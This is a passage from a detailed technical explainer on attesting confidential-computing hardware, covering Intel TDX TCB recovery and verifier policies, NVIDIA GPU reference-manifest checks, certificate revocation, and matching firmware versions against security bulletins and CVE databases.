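The verifier may also receive the file from the party it is checking. Intel requires operators to keep local copies of these files for production use instead of requesting them for every quote, and a data-centre operator can run the server that stores them. A dishonest operator could supply the standard version to a customer who expected the early one.

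Beekman (2025) raised this problem in *Act now* on behalf of Fortanix, which sells confidential computing products and advertised its own verifier as already fixed. Beekman wrote that valid versions had previously been at most six weeks apart. The gap grew to six months for the March 2024 recovery and to 12 months for the November 2024 one. A verifier that relied only on Intel's signatures could not tell the versions apart, and Fortanix warned Intel about this in September 2024.

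Fortanix had a commercial interest in the warning, but Intel's documentation confirms the 12-month gap and the default setting. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Scott_R_Intel, a moderator on Intel's customer forum, also acknowledged that further recoveries could occur within the 12 months. This soon happened when Intel began recovery 18 in November 2024 and recovery 20 the following August.

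According to Beekman, Intel began publishing a signed list of *TCB evaluation data numbers* in April 2025. These are the list numbers in the example, and each TCB Info file already contained its own. A verifier can use the new list to check which numbers exist and when each recovery took place, and then reject any file whose number is too low.

Intel also lets a verifier request a file by number. In the example, a request for list 42 in June 2026 would succeed. A request for list 40 would return an error because that list was no longer available, and a request for list 44 would fail because it did not exist yet.

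The signed list of numbers has its own expiry date, about a month after issue in Intel's sample. An operator who withheld the newest copy could therefore hide a recovery for about a month, whereas before it could do so for up to a year. This only helps verifiers that perform the new check, and Beekman advised customers of outside verification services to ask whether their service performs it.

### Missing advisories and unsupported processors

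Intel's list for recovery 18, in November 2024, revealed an error in Intel's library for checking quotes. The library ignored advisories in the file's separate section for TDX modules. In Intel's example, the library returned only five of the seven advisories for an OutOfDate platform, omitting INTEL-SA-01036 and INTEL-SA-01099.

The status and date were still correct, so a verifier that accepted only UpToDate platforms was unaffected. The error affected verifiers that accepted some outdated platforms depending on their advisories. For example, if a verifier's owner had decided to tolerate the five advisories that the library returned but not the two it omitted, the verifier would have accepted a platform that it should have rejected.

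Intel could not replace the library immediately, so it copied the missing advisories into another part of the file. For its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, the results were as follows:

| TDX module | Rest of the platform | Advisories before the workaround | Advisories after the workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | Correct | Correct |
| Outdated | Current | Some missing | Some missing |
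| Current | Outdated | Correct | Some repeated |
| Outdated | Outdated | Some missing | Correct |

The workaround did not help when only the TDX module was outdated. The error persisted in recovery 20, in August 2025, when Intel warned that the library might omit three more advisories. Intel expected a corrected library in late 2025 and said customers would then need time to adopt it.

Intel's early list for Recovery 19, by contrast, was too strict. Scott_R_Intel explained in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that it required some platforms to receive a microcode update through the BIOS when one loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Operators who had installed the necessary update could therefore get a worse result than they should have.

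Not every identifier in the advisory field refers to a flaw. Those that begin with INTEL-SA are security advisories, while those that begin with INTEL-DOC refer to other information about the platform. Two of the latter are for processors that Intel is ceasing to support:

- **INTEL-DOC-10000** indicates that free updates for the general market have ended. Intel may offer further updates for a fee.
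- **INTEL-DOC-10001** indicates that support has ended completely. From that date, Intel no longer provides updates or assesses the processor for vulnerabilities. A platform with this code cannot receive UpToDate or any similar status.

Without the second code, a processor that Intel has stopped checking for flaws could look safe because it has no new advisories. However, Intel adds each code only at the first recovery after the relevant date, and only to the newest list. With two recoveries a year and a 12-month delay for the standard version, a verifier using the default setting might not receive the code until about 18 months after Intel stopped looking for flaws.

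### Whether to accept an outdated platform

Intel supplies the status, but the verifier's owner decides which statuses to accept. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, applies each new list as soon as Intel publishes it. Intel warns customers that this makes results other than UpToDate relatively common after a recovery, and that customers may need to accept outdated platforms within limits to keep their services running.

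Intel provides sample policies for this purpose. One accepts any platform whose level is dated 15 February 2023 or later. Another accepts a platform if its firmware is current or its level is less than seven months old, although according to a comment in the sample code, both conditions must hold. Other samples check the platform's advisories against a list of permitted or forbidden ones.

*dcap-qvl* is more permissive. Its basic validity function accepts every status except Revoked, including OutOfDate, although a program that uses the library can add stricter checks.

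Applied to the example server in June 2026, with the early list, these policies give different answers:

| Policy | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only UpToDate | Reject | The status is OutOfDate |
| Require a date of 15 February 2023 or later | Accept | The level's date is March 2025 |
| Accept current firmware or a level under seven months old | Reject | The seven months ended in October 2025 |
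| Permit advisory Y only | Reject | The level also lists advisory X |
| Use the basic validity function in *dcap-qvl* | Accept | The status is not Revoked |

A fixed minimum date weakens over time unless someone keeps moving it forward. The seven-month policy counts from the date of the platform's own level, not from the date a newer level makes it outdated. With a recovery every six months, an operator would therefore have about one month to update.

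The policy on advisories rejects the server because of X, which its microcode has already fixed. The policy with the fixed date accepts it even though the server still has Y. To avoid both mistakes, the verifier's owner would have to identify the component each advisory concerns and compare that component's number with the fixed version.

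## 2023 to 2026: NVIDIA publishes reference values for its GPUs

Intel gives the verifier a status for a host processor's firmware, whereas NVIDIA publishes the expected hashes for its GPUs and the verifier compares them with the GPU's report. NIST had asked BIOS makers to do much the same in 2011. Customers can also have NVIDIA make the comparison. According to NVIDIA's *Releases* pages for the two services, it opened its Remote Attestation Service for the H100 on 29 July 2023 and its manifest service on 23 August.

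NVIDIA generates manifests as part of its driver and VBIOS builds. A full check of one GPU needs two manifests, one for the VBIOS release and one for the driver release.

### The steps of a GPU check

Gu and colleagues traced the procedure on an H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and in nvTrust, its open-source checking tools. The verifier, which can run in the customer's own virtual machine, works as follows:

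1. It generates a random number of 32 bytes, the nonce.
2. It collects the GPU's certificate chain. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and identity key, and the driver supplies the other three. The verifier checks the signatures and asks NVIDIA's online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It sends the nonce to the GPU and receives a signed report with 64 measurement records.
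4. It checks the report's signature and nonce.
5. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads the manifest for each.
6. It checks each manifest's format, certificates, signature and version.
7. It combines the reference values from the two manifests and compares the report with them, record by record.

If every step succeeds, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state.

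The chain must contain exactly five certificates. The check fails with any other number, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python tools then advises the user to reinstall the driver or try another version. Three of the certificates come from the driver, which would explain this advice.

An NVIDIA GPU derives its attestation key from a secret in its fuses and measurements of specific firmware, so changing that firmware produces a different key. The GPU supplies a certificate for this key, signed with its permanent identity key. The verifier also checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report. AMD's processors derive their keys on the same principle, but AMD's server issues the certificate for each key.

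Before using the manifests, the verifier also gets the driver and VBIOS versions from the driver and compares them with those in the GPU's report. NVIDIA's Python tool returns an error if either version differs. In that case, NVIDIA recommends looking up the versions with a separate command and then reinstalling the driver or trying another one.

This check helps find faults but is weak against a malicious driver, which could return whatever versions the report contains. The hashes give better protection, because altered firmware that reported a false version would still need hashes that match the manifest for that version.

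### What the records cover

NVIDIA's measurements include settings and states as well as firmware:

| Group | What NVIDIA measures |
|---|---|
| Static hardware configuration | Parameters that define the GPU's basic setup |
| Firmware and VBIOS | The versions running on the GPU |
| Hardware initialization state | The state of the hardware during start-up |
| Runtime state | States and settings that can change during operation |
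| Driver microcode | Code that the driver loads and the GPU runs |
| Signed opaque data | Data structures whose format NVIDIA does not publish |

The driver microcode runs on the GPU and has nothing to do with the host processor's microcode.

A GPU with genuine firmware can fail the comparison because of its settings or state. Starting it in a mode for software developers can cause this, and NVIDIA's repair of faulty memory also changes the measurements of some Hopper GPUs. The version of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* that covers all of the company's tools lists possible causes of a mismatch ranging from incorrect settings to harmful activity. For all of them, it advises users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and repeat the check. If the mismatch remains, it advises them to stop using the device and inform the machine's owner.

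To find the cause of a mismatch, an investigator would want to know which record differs and what it measures. NVIDIA's sample manifest labels records with names such as "Measurement_0" and "Measurement_1", so the investigator can't tell from the name whether a record holds a fuse setting or firmware.

The remote service's results have also become less detailed about mismatches. In version 1.0 of the result format, the service could list each mismatched record with the GPU's value and the reference value. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists no such field for versions 2.0 and 3.0. A relying party that sees only a version 3.0 result can tell that the comparison failed, but not which records didn't match. NVIDIA's Python command-line tool does print the number of each mismatched record.

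### From two version numbers to two manifests

The verifier finds a manifest by its name, which includes the version number. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* has a real example of each kind for the Hopper generation. Suppose an H100 reports driver 535.104.05 and VBIOS 96.00.5E.00.01:

| Version in the report | Name of the manifest |
|---|---|
| Driver 535.104.05 | NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 |
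| VBIOS 96.00.5E.00.01 | NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001 |

The driver manifest's name is easy to construct from the chip name, GH100, and the driver version. The VBIOS manifest's name ends with the VBIOS version without its dots, but the three numbers before it identify the board and product variant, so the version alone is not enough to find the manifest.

The naming pattern for VBIOS manifests in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* has only three variable parts (board number, product variant and board identifier), but the real name has four. A developer who followed the pattern literally would request a file that does not exist. NVIDIA's own tools construct the name automatically. Anyone else can look it up in the service's public list, which clients can filter by device type and manifest format, according to NVIDIA's *Get RIM IDs* page.

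The verifier then requests each manifest by name. A wiki page of the IETF, which worked through a request for a network card's manifest in April 2025, lists the contents of the response:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| id | The manifest's name |
| rim | The signed manifest itself, encoded as text |
| sha256 | A hash |
| last_updated | The date and time of the last update |
| rim_format | "TCG" for the SWID format, "CORIM" for the newer one |
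| request_id | An identifier for this request |

For a GPU, decoding the second field produces an XML file in the SWID format, which NVIDIA uses for all Hopper and Blackwell manifests. (The network card's manifest used CoRIM.)

The signature is inside this file, so anyone who intercepts the download can withhold the manifest but cannot change it undetected. The date of the last update is outside the file, so the signature doesn't protect it. The service also doesn't specify how long a client may keep a copy, so each verifier's owner has to decide when to download a manifest again.

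NVIDIA's sample file is for driver 590.16 on the Blackwell chip GB100. Each entry contains a record number, a label showing whether the record is active, the number of permitted values and a 48-byte hash for each value. The file also includes certificates for its signing key, and the verifier completes the certificate chain with its own copy of the root certificate.

Sometimes there is no manifest to download. NVIDIA says that confidential computing may not support the driver or VBIOS version, and advises customers not to use a version that keeps failing. The remote service has separate error codes for a manifest that does not exist and one that it could not download, because a network failure is unrelated to the firmware. A missing manifest leaves the verifier no basis for accepting the version, but it is not evidence that anyone has altered the GPU.

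### What a successful result contains

The verifier records the outcome of each check in its own field. In *GPU remote attestation with Intel® Trust Authority*, Intel (2026) gives a sample result for Blackwell GPUs with driver 590.48.01 and VBIOS 97.00.D9.00.35. These are its main fields, without the prefix "x-nvidia-gpu-" that all but the last one have:

| What the verifier checked | Field | Result |
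|---|---|---|
| The report contains the right nonce | attestation-report-nonce-match | true |
| The report's signature is valid | attestation-report-signature-verified | true |
| The certificate's firmware identifier agrees with the report | attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match | true |
| The verifier obtained both manifests | driver-rim-fetched, vbios-rim-fetched | true |
| Both manifests have the right format | driver-rim-schema-validated, vbios-rim-schema-validated | true |
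| Both manifests have valid signatures | driver-rim-signature-verified, vbios-rim-signature-verified | true |
| Both manifests are for the right versions | driver-rim-version-match, vbios-rim-version-match | true |
| The manifests do not conflict | vbios-index-no-conflict | true |
| The measurements match the reference values | measres | success |

Other fields record whether secure boot was on and whether the GPU's debugging functions were off.

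A result can cover up to eight GPUs, each with its own set of fields, and one overall field indicates whether the whole group passed. Intel recommends this overall field as the main one for a policy to check, but a customer who wants to detect later changes should also keep the individual versions and device identifiers.

In the sample, the GPU's certificates last until the end of 9999, so in practice they never expire. The certificates for the driver manifest expire in December 2027 and those for the VBIOS manifest in October 2027. NVIDIA advises customers whose manifest has an expired certificate to install a newer version. A GPU that passes can therefore start failing on the expiry date even if its firmware hasn't changed, but that date is unrelated to the discovery of a flaw. NVIDIA can withdraw a manifest sooner by revoking its certificate.

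### Why two manifests cannot cover the same record

The driver and VBIOS manifests use the same numbering for their records. In each manifest, NVIDIA marks as active the records that the manifest covers. In this hypothetical example, the hashes have four characters and there are only four records:

| Record | Driver manifest | VBIOS manifest | GPU's report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inactive | 5d20 | 5d20 | Match |
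| 1 | c8e1 or 03fb | Inactive | 03fb | Match |
| 2 | Inactive | Inactive | 9a77 | No reference value |
| 3 | 61be | 2f90 | 2f90 | Conflict |

Record 3 is active in both manifests with different values. If the verifier required both values, no GPU could pass. If it accepted either, a GPU could pass with a VBIOS measurement that the VBIOS manifest excludes and that NVIDIA had never approved for that release, because the driver manifest lists it. NVIDIA's verifier instead treats any record that is active in both manifests as an error.

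An overlap is more likely to come from a mistake in the manifests than from an attack, since NVIDIA signs both files. NVIDIA advises trying a different driver or VBIOS version and reporting the problem. Its Python tool also rejects a single manifest that assigns several measurements to the same record number.

Record 2 is not active in either manifest, so no value in it can cause a mismatch. The report has 64 records, but the verifier can compare only those that NVIDIA marks as active.

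An untested combination, such as an old VBIOS with a new driver, can also pass because the two have separate manifests. NVIDIA lists the combinations it supports in its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, but no field in the result shows whether the GPU is running one of them. A cautious relying party can take the two version numbers from the result and look up the pair in the matrix.

### The driver manifest does not cover the driver

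The name of the driver manifest is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user described compiling and loading a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel module, the main part of the driver on the host. The user expected the check to fail, but it passed.

According to a reply in the thread, the driver measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The GPU measures this firmware along with its VBIOS and fuses, but NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. A match with the manifest for driver 535.104.05 therefore identifies the firmware as coming from that driver release, but does not show which driver code the host is running.

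This limitation is serious because the driver handles the keys that protect data passing between it and the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive all of these keys from it. The H100 uses 44 of them for different kinds of traffic. A modified driver could leak the shared secret or the keys, and the GPU's report would still match both manifests.

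The protection has to come from the host processor. Its attestation can include a measurement of the virtual machine's disk image, which contains the driver. The user in the thread suggested two Linux features for this: IMA, which measures files as the system opens them, and dm-verity, which detects changes to a disk. A customer who checks only the GPU does not benefit from either feature.

The user also asked whether anyone could calculate the driver measurements independently, without querying a GPU. The reply did not provide a method.

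### What researchers could reconstruct on an H100

Gu and colleagues of IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to find out what happens behind these checks. Their server had eight H100 GPUs and two AMD processors with SEV-SNP, but they could test only one GPU at a time because their system did not support confidential mode on several at once.

The researchers added code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to follow its communication with the GPU, and placed modified libraries between applications and the parts that NVIDIA does not publish. They then compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents, presentations and forum posts. From this, they reconstructed the certificate chain, the start-up sequence, the keys and most of the routes by which data reaches the GPU.

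The researchers took the start-up sequence partly from an NVIDIA engineer's forum post. It begins with a separate security chip, if the board has one. Both this chip and permanent code in the GPU check the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor. The GPU System Processor (GSP) starts next, followed by another security processor, SEC2. The GSP's part of the sequence is visible in the driver's source code, but the handover to SEC2 takes place inside the GPU, where the researchers could not observe it.

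Gu and colleagues could not establish with certainty which processor produces the attestation report. NVIDIA attributes this job to the Foundation Security Processor in a 2023 presentation, but to SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference does not affect security, since a customer has to trust both processors. That seems right for deciding whether to trust the GPU, but someone assessing a flaw in one of these processors would need to know whether the flaw could lead to forged reports.

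The GPU's control registers were another obstacle. These are small storage locations through which software configures the hardware, and in confidential mode the GPU should hide most of them from the host. Gu and colleagues tested this with about 4.2 million reads in each mode:

| Result of a read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

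In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. That is good evidence that the barrier works, but 1,042 locations still returned other values. NVIDIA does not publish what the registers at these locations do, so the researchers could not assess whether leaving them accessible is dangerous. They called on NVIDIA to explain.

They also found weaknesses in how the driver and the GPU communicate. Commands between the driver and the GSP pass through memory that the host can read and change. NVIDIA encrypts the contents of each command but leaves much of the surrounding information readable, including the markers that show which command comes next. An attacker who controls the host could observe this activity and might be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. Larger data transfers between the driver and the GSP took noticeably longer, which could reveal how much data was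 moving.

Gu and colleagues did not read customers' data or model weights in this way. They could not assess how CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs, protects its transfers, because those parts of the software are closed-source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

Comparing hashes detects only alterations to firmware, so it cannot detect these weaknesses, which come from NVIDIA's design. If the part of the GPU that makes the measurement is sound, a matching hash is strong evidence that the GPU is running what NVIDIA released, but it is not evidence of what the firmware does. NVIDIA distributes much of the relevant firmware without source code. If NVIDIA released firmware with a hidden function, its manifest would contain the correct hash for that firmware, and every GPU running it would pass.

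### Checking locally or through NVIDIA

With the remote service, the customer's software collects the report and certificates and sends them to NVIDIA. NVIDIA runs the check in a protected cloud enclave and returns the result as a signed token. One of the service's error codes is for failing to obtain a "Nitro" attestation document, which suggests the enclave uses Amazon's Nitro technology.

With the local verifier, the customer's own machine performs the comparison, but it still depends on NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, it uses NVIDIA's online services for both manifests and certificate status. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* instead describes local checking as having "zero network dependencies after setup". The first description is more reliable because it matches the steps that Gu and colleagues observed.

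A customer can remove part of this dependence by reading manifests from a local folder, an option described in NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide*. This option does not cover certificate status. For sites without an outside connection, NVIDIA has Trust Outpost, a product that stores copies of both the manifests and the certificate status. Access requires an agreement with NVIDIA, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

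| | Remote service | Local verifier | Trust Outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the comparison takes place | NVIDIA's cloud service | The customer's machine | The customer's premises |
| Source of manifests | NVIDIA's manifest service | NVIDIA's manifest service or a local folder | Stored copies from NVIDIA |
| Source of certificate status | NVIDIA's online service | NVIDIA's online service | Stored copies from NVIDIA |

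NVIDIA gives the remote service its highest security rating and the other two options a slightly lower one. Which is better depends on who needs the result. A customer who runs the local verifier in a protected virtual machine and uses the result there can inspect the code and does not have to trust NVIDIA's comparison. A company that wants proof before it sends its model to that machine would also need the host processor's attestation to show that the verifier is genuine, because a dishonest administrator could have modified it to pass everything. With the remote service, the company can check NVIDIA's signature on the token instead.

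Intel's Trust Authority combines the two checks. It examines the host processor's quote, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA and puts NVIDIA's token inside its own token. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel returns no token, even if the host processor would have passed. Intel can use a local GPU verifier to reduce this risk, but that verifier still needs NVIDIA's manifests and certificate status.

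NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 it would require an access key for its attestation services and slow down requests without one. Customers without an enterprise licence may use the services to develop a confidential computing product, but not to sell one. NVIDIA also collects users' IP addresses and the unique identities of their GPUs, so an operator that wants to keep the size or location of its GPU fleet private has a reason to prefer stored copies.

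### Which GPUs NVIDIA's services support

NVIDIA's remote service has supported the Blackwell generation since 29 January 2025. In June 2026, Intel listed the H100 and B200 as the GPUs it and its customers had tested. Intel's client software also supports the H200 and B100. According to NVIDIA's *Compatibility* page, Blackwell GPUs need driver series 575 or later, but the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell needs 580 or later.

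Some of NVIDIA's documentation is out of date. Its description of the result fields still defines the architecture check as confirming that the GPU is "either AMPERE or HOPPER", the two generations before Blackwell. The Python troubleshooting guide has the same limitation in one of its error codes. Blackwell GPUs pass this check in Intel's sample, so the wording does not reflect a real restriction.

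NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers design list new support in version 1.1.0 for the eight-GPU board of the B300, the GPU in the server at the start of this account. NVIDIA promotes confidential computing on its newer Rubin generation in *Confidential AI Solutions*. This does not guarantee that a manifest exists for a particular Rubin driver or VBIOS, but customers can check the public list of manifests without an access key.

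A verifier can't use NVIDIA's manifests to check AMD's Instinct GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Even if another accelerator uses SPDM, the verifier needs its maker's reference values and explanation of what each measurement block contains.

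## 2023 to 2026: Finding out whether a matching version has known flaws

A match with NVIDIA's manifests shows that a GPU is running a release NVIDIA published, but NVIDIA may since have found flaws in that release. The manifest does not change when this happens, so the verifier needs newer information from another source. NVIDIA can revoke the certificate behind a manifest, which withdraws the whole release, and it publishes security bulletins about individual flaws. NVIDIA's verifier checks for revocation automatically, but someone else has to check the GPU's version against the bulletins.

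### Withdrawing a release by revoking its certificate

NVIDIA opened its certificate status service in July 2023 for the H100 and its driver and VBIOS manifests. It added NVSwitch chips and their manifests in August 2024. The service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The verifier sends an identifier for each certificate and receives a signed response of "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

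If NVIDIA has revoked a certificate in the GPU's own chain, it advises the customer to stop using the device or software and get a replacement. If the revoked certificate is in a manifest's chain, the driver or VBIOS is "no longer usable" and the customer has to switch to an unrevoked version.

| Finding for a manifest's certificate | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|
| Good | NVIDIA has not withdrawn the release, which may still have known flaws |
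| Revoked | NVIDIA has withdrawn the release |
| Revoked, with the reason CERT_HOLD | NVIDIA has suspended the certificate, and the result includes a warning |
| Unknown | The service cannot vouch for the certificate |
| No answer | The verifier could not reach the service, which is not evidence about the firmware |

Under the general rules for certificates, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can later lift, while other revocations are permanent. NVIDIA could use a hold while it investigates a suspected flaw, but it does not explain in its description of the warning when it would use one.

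A relying party needs the newest result format to see these differences. In version 2.0, NVIDIA combines the checks on a manifest's certificates into one true-or-false field, so an expired certificate and a revoked one both produce "false". Version 3.0 has separate fields for a certificate's expiry date, status and reason for revocation. No version has a field for a CVE number or a flaw's severity.

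Revocation therefore gives customers less choice than Intel's TCB levels, which let each customer decide whether to accept an outdated processor. NVIDIA must either leave a release in good standing or revoke it for every customer who checks. If it revoked a widely used VBIOS on the day it published a fix, GPUs that operators had not yet updated would immediately start failing their checks.

NVIDIA does not appear to have published its criteria for revoking a manifest's certificate, or a list of any releases it has withdrawn this way. An outsider could compile such a list by downloading every manifest in the public catalogue and checking each certificate with the status service. Without such a list, a customer has no good reason to assume that NVIDIA revokes the certificates of releases with serious flaws.

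### What NVIDIA puts in its bulletins

A security bulletin identifies each flaw by its CVE number, which comes from a shared international catalogue, so that different organisations can refer to the same flaw. It also gives each flaw's severity score, from 0 to 10, under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

NVIDIA announces a flaw in a bulletin if it scores 4.0 or more and in a product's release notes if it scores less, according to its security response team's *PSIRT Policies* (2022). NVIDIA reserves the right to deviate from this. It "may" publish a bulletin for a flaw in another company's software inside an NVIDIA product.

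A verifier that finds no bulletin for a version can't conclude that the version has no known flaws, because NVIDIA normally publishes only once it has a fix or workaround, does not share the findings of its internal security tests, and does not promise to fix every flaw. NVIDIA's scores reflect average risk across many kinds of installation, but a flaw that lets one customer crash a GPU matters more to a company that rents GPUs to strangers than to a laboratory with a single team of users.

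### Following one bulletin back to a GPU

On 4 March 2025, NVIDIA published bulletin 5561 on the Hopper version of HGX, the eight-GPU board that it supplies to server makers. The bulletin covers two flaws, one of which is in the HGX management controller (HMC), a small computer that manages the board and communicates with the server's BMC.

| | CVE-2024-0114 | CVE-2024-0141 |
|---|---|---|
| Component | HMC | GPU VBIOS |
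| Severity | 8.1 (high) | 6.8 (medium) |
| Who could exploit it | Someone with administrator access to the BMC | A customer with access to the GPU |
| Possible result | Control of the HMC, including running code and altering data | A GPU that stops working |

An alert by the UAE Cyber Security Council gives the affected releases under two names each:

| HGX release | Firmware name | Status |
|---|---|---|
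| 1.3.0 and 1.3.1 | HGX-22.10-1-rc57 | Affected |
| 1.3.2 | HGX-22.10-1-rc59 | Affected |
| 1.4.0 | HGX-22.10-1-rc63 | Affected |
| 1.5.0 | HGX-22.10-1-rc67 | Affected |
| 1.6.0 and later | Not given | Fixed |

Neither name appears in a GPU's attestation report, which contains a VBIOS version such as 96.00.DA.00.0C. To connect either name to this version, the verifier's owner needs a document that lists the version of every component in a package. NVIDIA's *Version 25.10.1*, the release notes for an update to its own H100 and H200 servers, is such a document.

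Suppose an H100 in one of those servers reports VBIOS 96.00.DA.00.0C. The owner can then proceed as follows:

1. Compare the GPU's measurements with the manifest for that VBIOS. They match, so the version number is credible.
2. Find the version in the release notes. It belongs to release 25.10.1, which also contains HMC firmware HGX-22.10-1-rc81.
3. Compare rc81 with the affected firmware names in the bulletin. The highest is rc67.
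4. Conclude that the release probably contains both fixes.

The conclusion is only probable because it assumes that a higher "rc" number always means a later release. This is true of the four names in the bulletin.

The HMC flaw poses a bigger problem because the GPU's report covers the VBIOS but not the HMC. The owner therefore has to assume that the operator installed the whole package successfully. If the HMC update failed, the GPU would still match its manifest, but the server would still have the more severe of the two flaws. To rule this out, the verifier would need evidence from the HMC itself.

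The method fails for NVIDIA's next bulletin on the same firmware, dated 2 September 2025. The bulletin covers CVE-2025-23301, a VBIOS setting that could let an attacker choose an unsafe level of debugging access, and CVE-2025-23302, the same kind of flaw in LS10, the NVSwitch chip. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), the VBIOS flaw has a score of 4.2 and affects Hopper releases up to 1.7.1 and Blackwell releases up to 1.2.0.

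The owner now has to find out whether rc81 is later than 1.7.1. The March names do not help, because the "rc" numbers rise by two between some releases and by four between others. The package's file name contains "250724", probably for 24 July 2025, but NVIDIA could have included the fix before it announced the flaw. Only a list that gives both names for the same release would settle this.

### Bulletins that a program can read

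An operator with thousands of GPUs cannot do this by hand for every bulletin. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard file format for security bulletins. A CSAF file lists products and versions and, for each flaw, which of them are affected, fixed, not affected or still under investigation. A program can download the file and compare it with the operator's inventory.

In October 2025, NVIDIA began publishing an initial set of bulletins in this format on GitHub, along with a readable version and a separate file for each CVE. It planned to extend the coverage and add older bulletins gradually. NVIDIA later announced that from 1 October 2026 it would "only" publish bulletins on GitHub, but in the same notice it promised to keep all of them available on its website. Until NVIDIA clarifies this, a careful operator would check both.

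A related type of statement, VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), covers whether a flaw in a component affects the product that contains it. Suppose a BMC's firmware includes a network library with a known flaw but never calls the faulty function. A scanner that recognises the library would still report the flaw. By issuing a VEX statement that the firmware is "not affected", the vendor can save every customer from investigating the false alarm. The customer has to take the vendor's word for it, and the statement needs to identify a specific release, because a later one might start using the function.

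NVIDIA publishes VEX statements for AI Enterprise, its commercial software collection, according to NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Response*. These statements do not cover GPU or server firmware. CSAF files can also record that a product is not affected by a vulnerability, but the description of NVIDIA's CSAF collection on GitHub does not mention VEX.

Even with a standard format like CSAF, a program may be unable to connect the name "1.7.1" with VBIOS 96.00.DA.00.0C. CSAF files can include file hashes and other identifiers next to a product's name, so a vendor could add the names of the affected manifests. The verifier already has the name of the manifest it used and could look it up directly.

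### Version numbers that do not line up

The public record for CVE-2025-23301 can mislead a program because of the mismatch. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025), a copy kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the platform as "VBIOS" and the affected versions as "All versions prior to and including 1.7.1". A program that took this literally would compare 1.7.1 with the GPU's actual VBIOS version. Every Hopper VBIOS version in NVIDIA's examples begins with 96, so the program would treat them all as newer than 1.7.1 and therefore safe.

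A scanner can also wrongly flag corrected firmware. Vulners, a commercial vulnerability database, lists the product as "hgx" with two version ranges, one ending at 1.7.1 and the other at 1.2.0. The first is for Hopper and the second for Blackwell, but the product name no longer shows this. A scanner using these entries could flag a Blackwell board running the corrected release 1.3.0, because 1.3.0 is lower than 1.7.1.

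Some version descriptions are unsuitable for comparison. For CVE-2025-23337, another flaw that lets a BMC administrator take over the HMC, GCVE (2025) lists the affected versions as "GB200 1.2, GB300 0.8 dev drop, B300 0.6". For CVE-2025-23285, a flaw in NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines, GCVE lists only "R535, R570". These are whole driver series, so the record does not show which driver in each series contains the fix.

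Even when driver numbers are complete, the verifier needs a minimum version for each driver series, because NVIDIA maintains several at once. Suppose NVIDIA fixes a flaw in drivers 535.300 and 580.100. Driver 580.65 still has the flaw, but it would pass a single minimum of 535.300.

Release 25.10.1 contains VBIOS version 96.00.DA.00.0C for the H100 and 96.00.DA.00.11 for the H200. The last part differs between the two products, so a higher number there does not necessarily mean newer firmware. A program also has to read each part as a base-16 number, because some parts contain letters.

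In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a company asked about a driver flaw that NVIDIA had published in May 2026 with a severity score of 8.8. The company ran several models of Dell server for a financial customer, with drivers from the 535, 575 and 580 series. It could not tell whether driver 575.57.08 on its H100s was affected or what to install instead, and Dell had referred it to NVIDIA. If a bulletin has no entry for a driver series, a customer cannot tell whether the series is unaffected or no longer maintained.

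A server maker that puts NVIDIA's firmware into its own update package may give the package its own version number. The operator then needs that maker's notes to find out which NVIDIA release is inside.

### Fixes and flaws without a number of their own

A developer can also copy a single security fix into an older version of a program, a practice called *backporting*. The program's main version number often stays the same, and only a suffix changes. NVIDIA's server firmware release notes, *Version 25.12.2*, list an update to "openssh-10.0p1-2" among the BMC fixes. OpenSSH is a widely used program for remote access, and the final "-2" looks like a packager's revision number. A scanner that read only "10.0p1" could report a flaw that the packager had already fixed in that revision.

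If someone backports a fix to firmware without changing its name, a hash can distinguish the two builds but a version number cannot. The verifier would need a reference value for the corrected build and would have to stop accepting the old build's value.

In the same release notes, NVIDIA reports security fixes in the BMC's bootloader for "squashfs vulnerabilities" but gives no CVE numbers. Squashfs, a compressed file system common in small devices, is one of the components bundled into the firmware. An owner can infer that earlier BMC firmware had these flaws, but would not find this release by searching for a CVE number. With a full list of the components in each release, the owner could check each one separately.

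Some weaknesses have no CVE number and no corrected version. GPUThor, which researchers disclosed in August 2026, is a Rowhammer attack, in which a program reads GPU memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring cells. According to OSG (2026), a consortium for sharing research computing, it can overwhelm the error correction that stopped two earlier attacks of this kind. NVIDIA published guidance, but nobody assigned a CVE number. A lookup by firmware version would therefore return nothing for this attack, even in an up-to-date database.

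### Delays in the public databases

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, has traditionally filled many of these gaps. Its analysts add standard product names, version ranges and their own severity scores to CVE records, and many scanners rely on this data.

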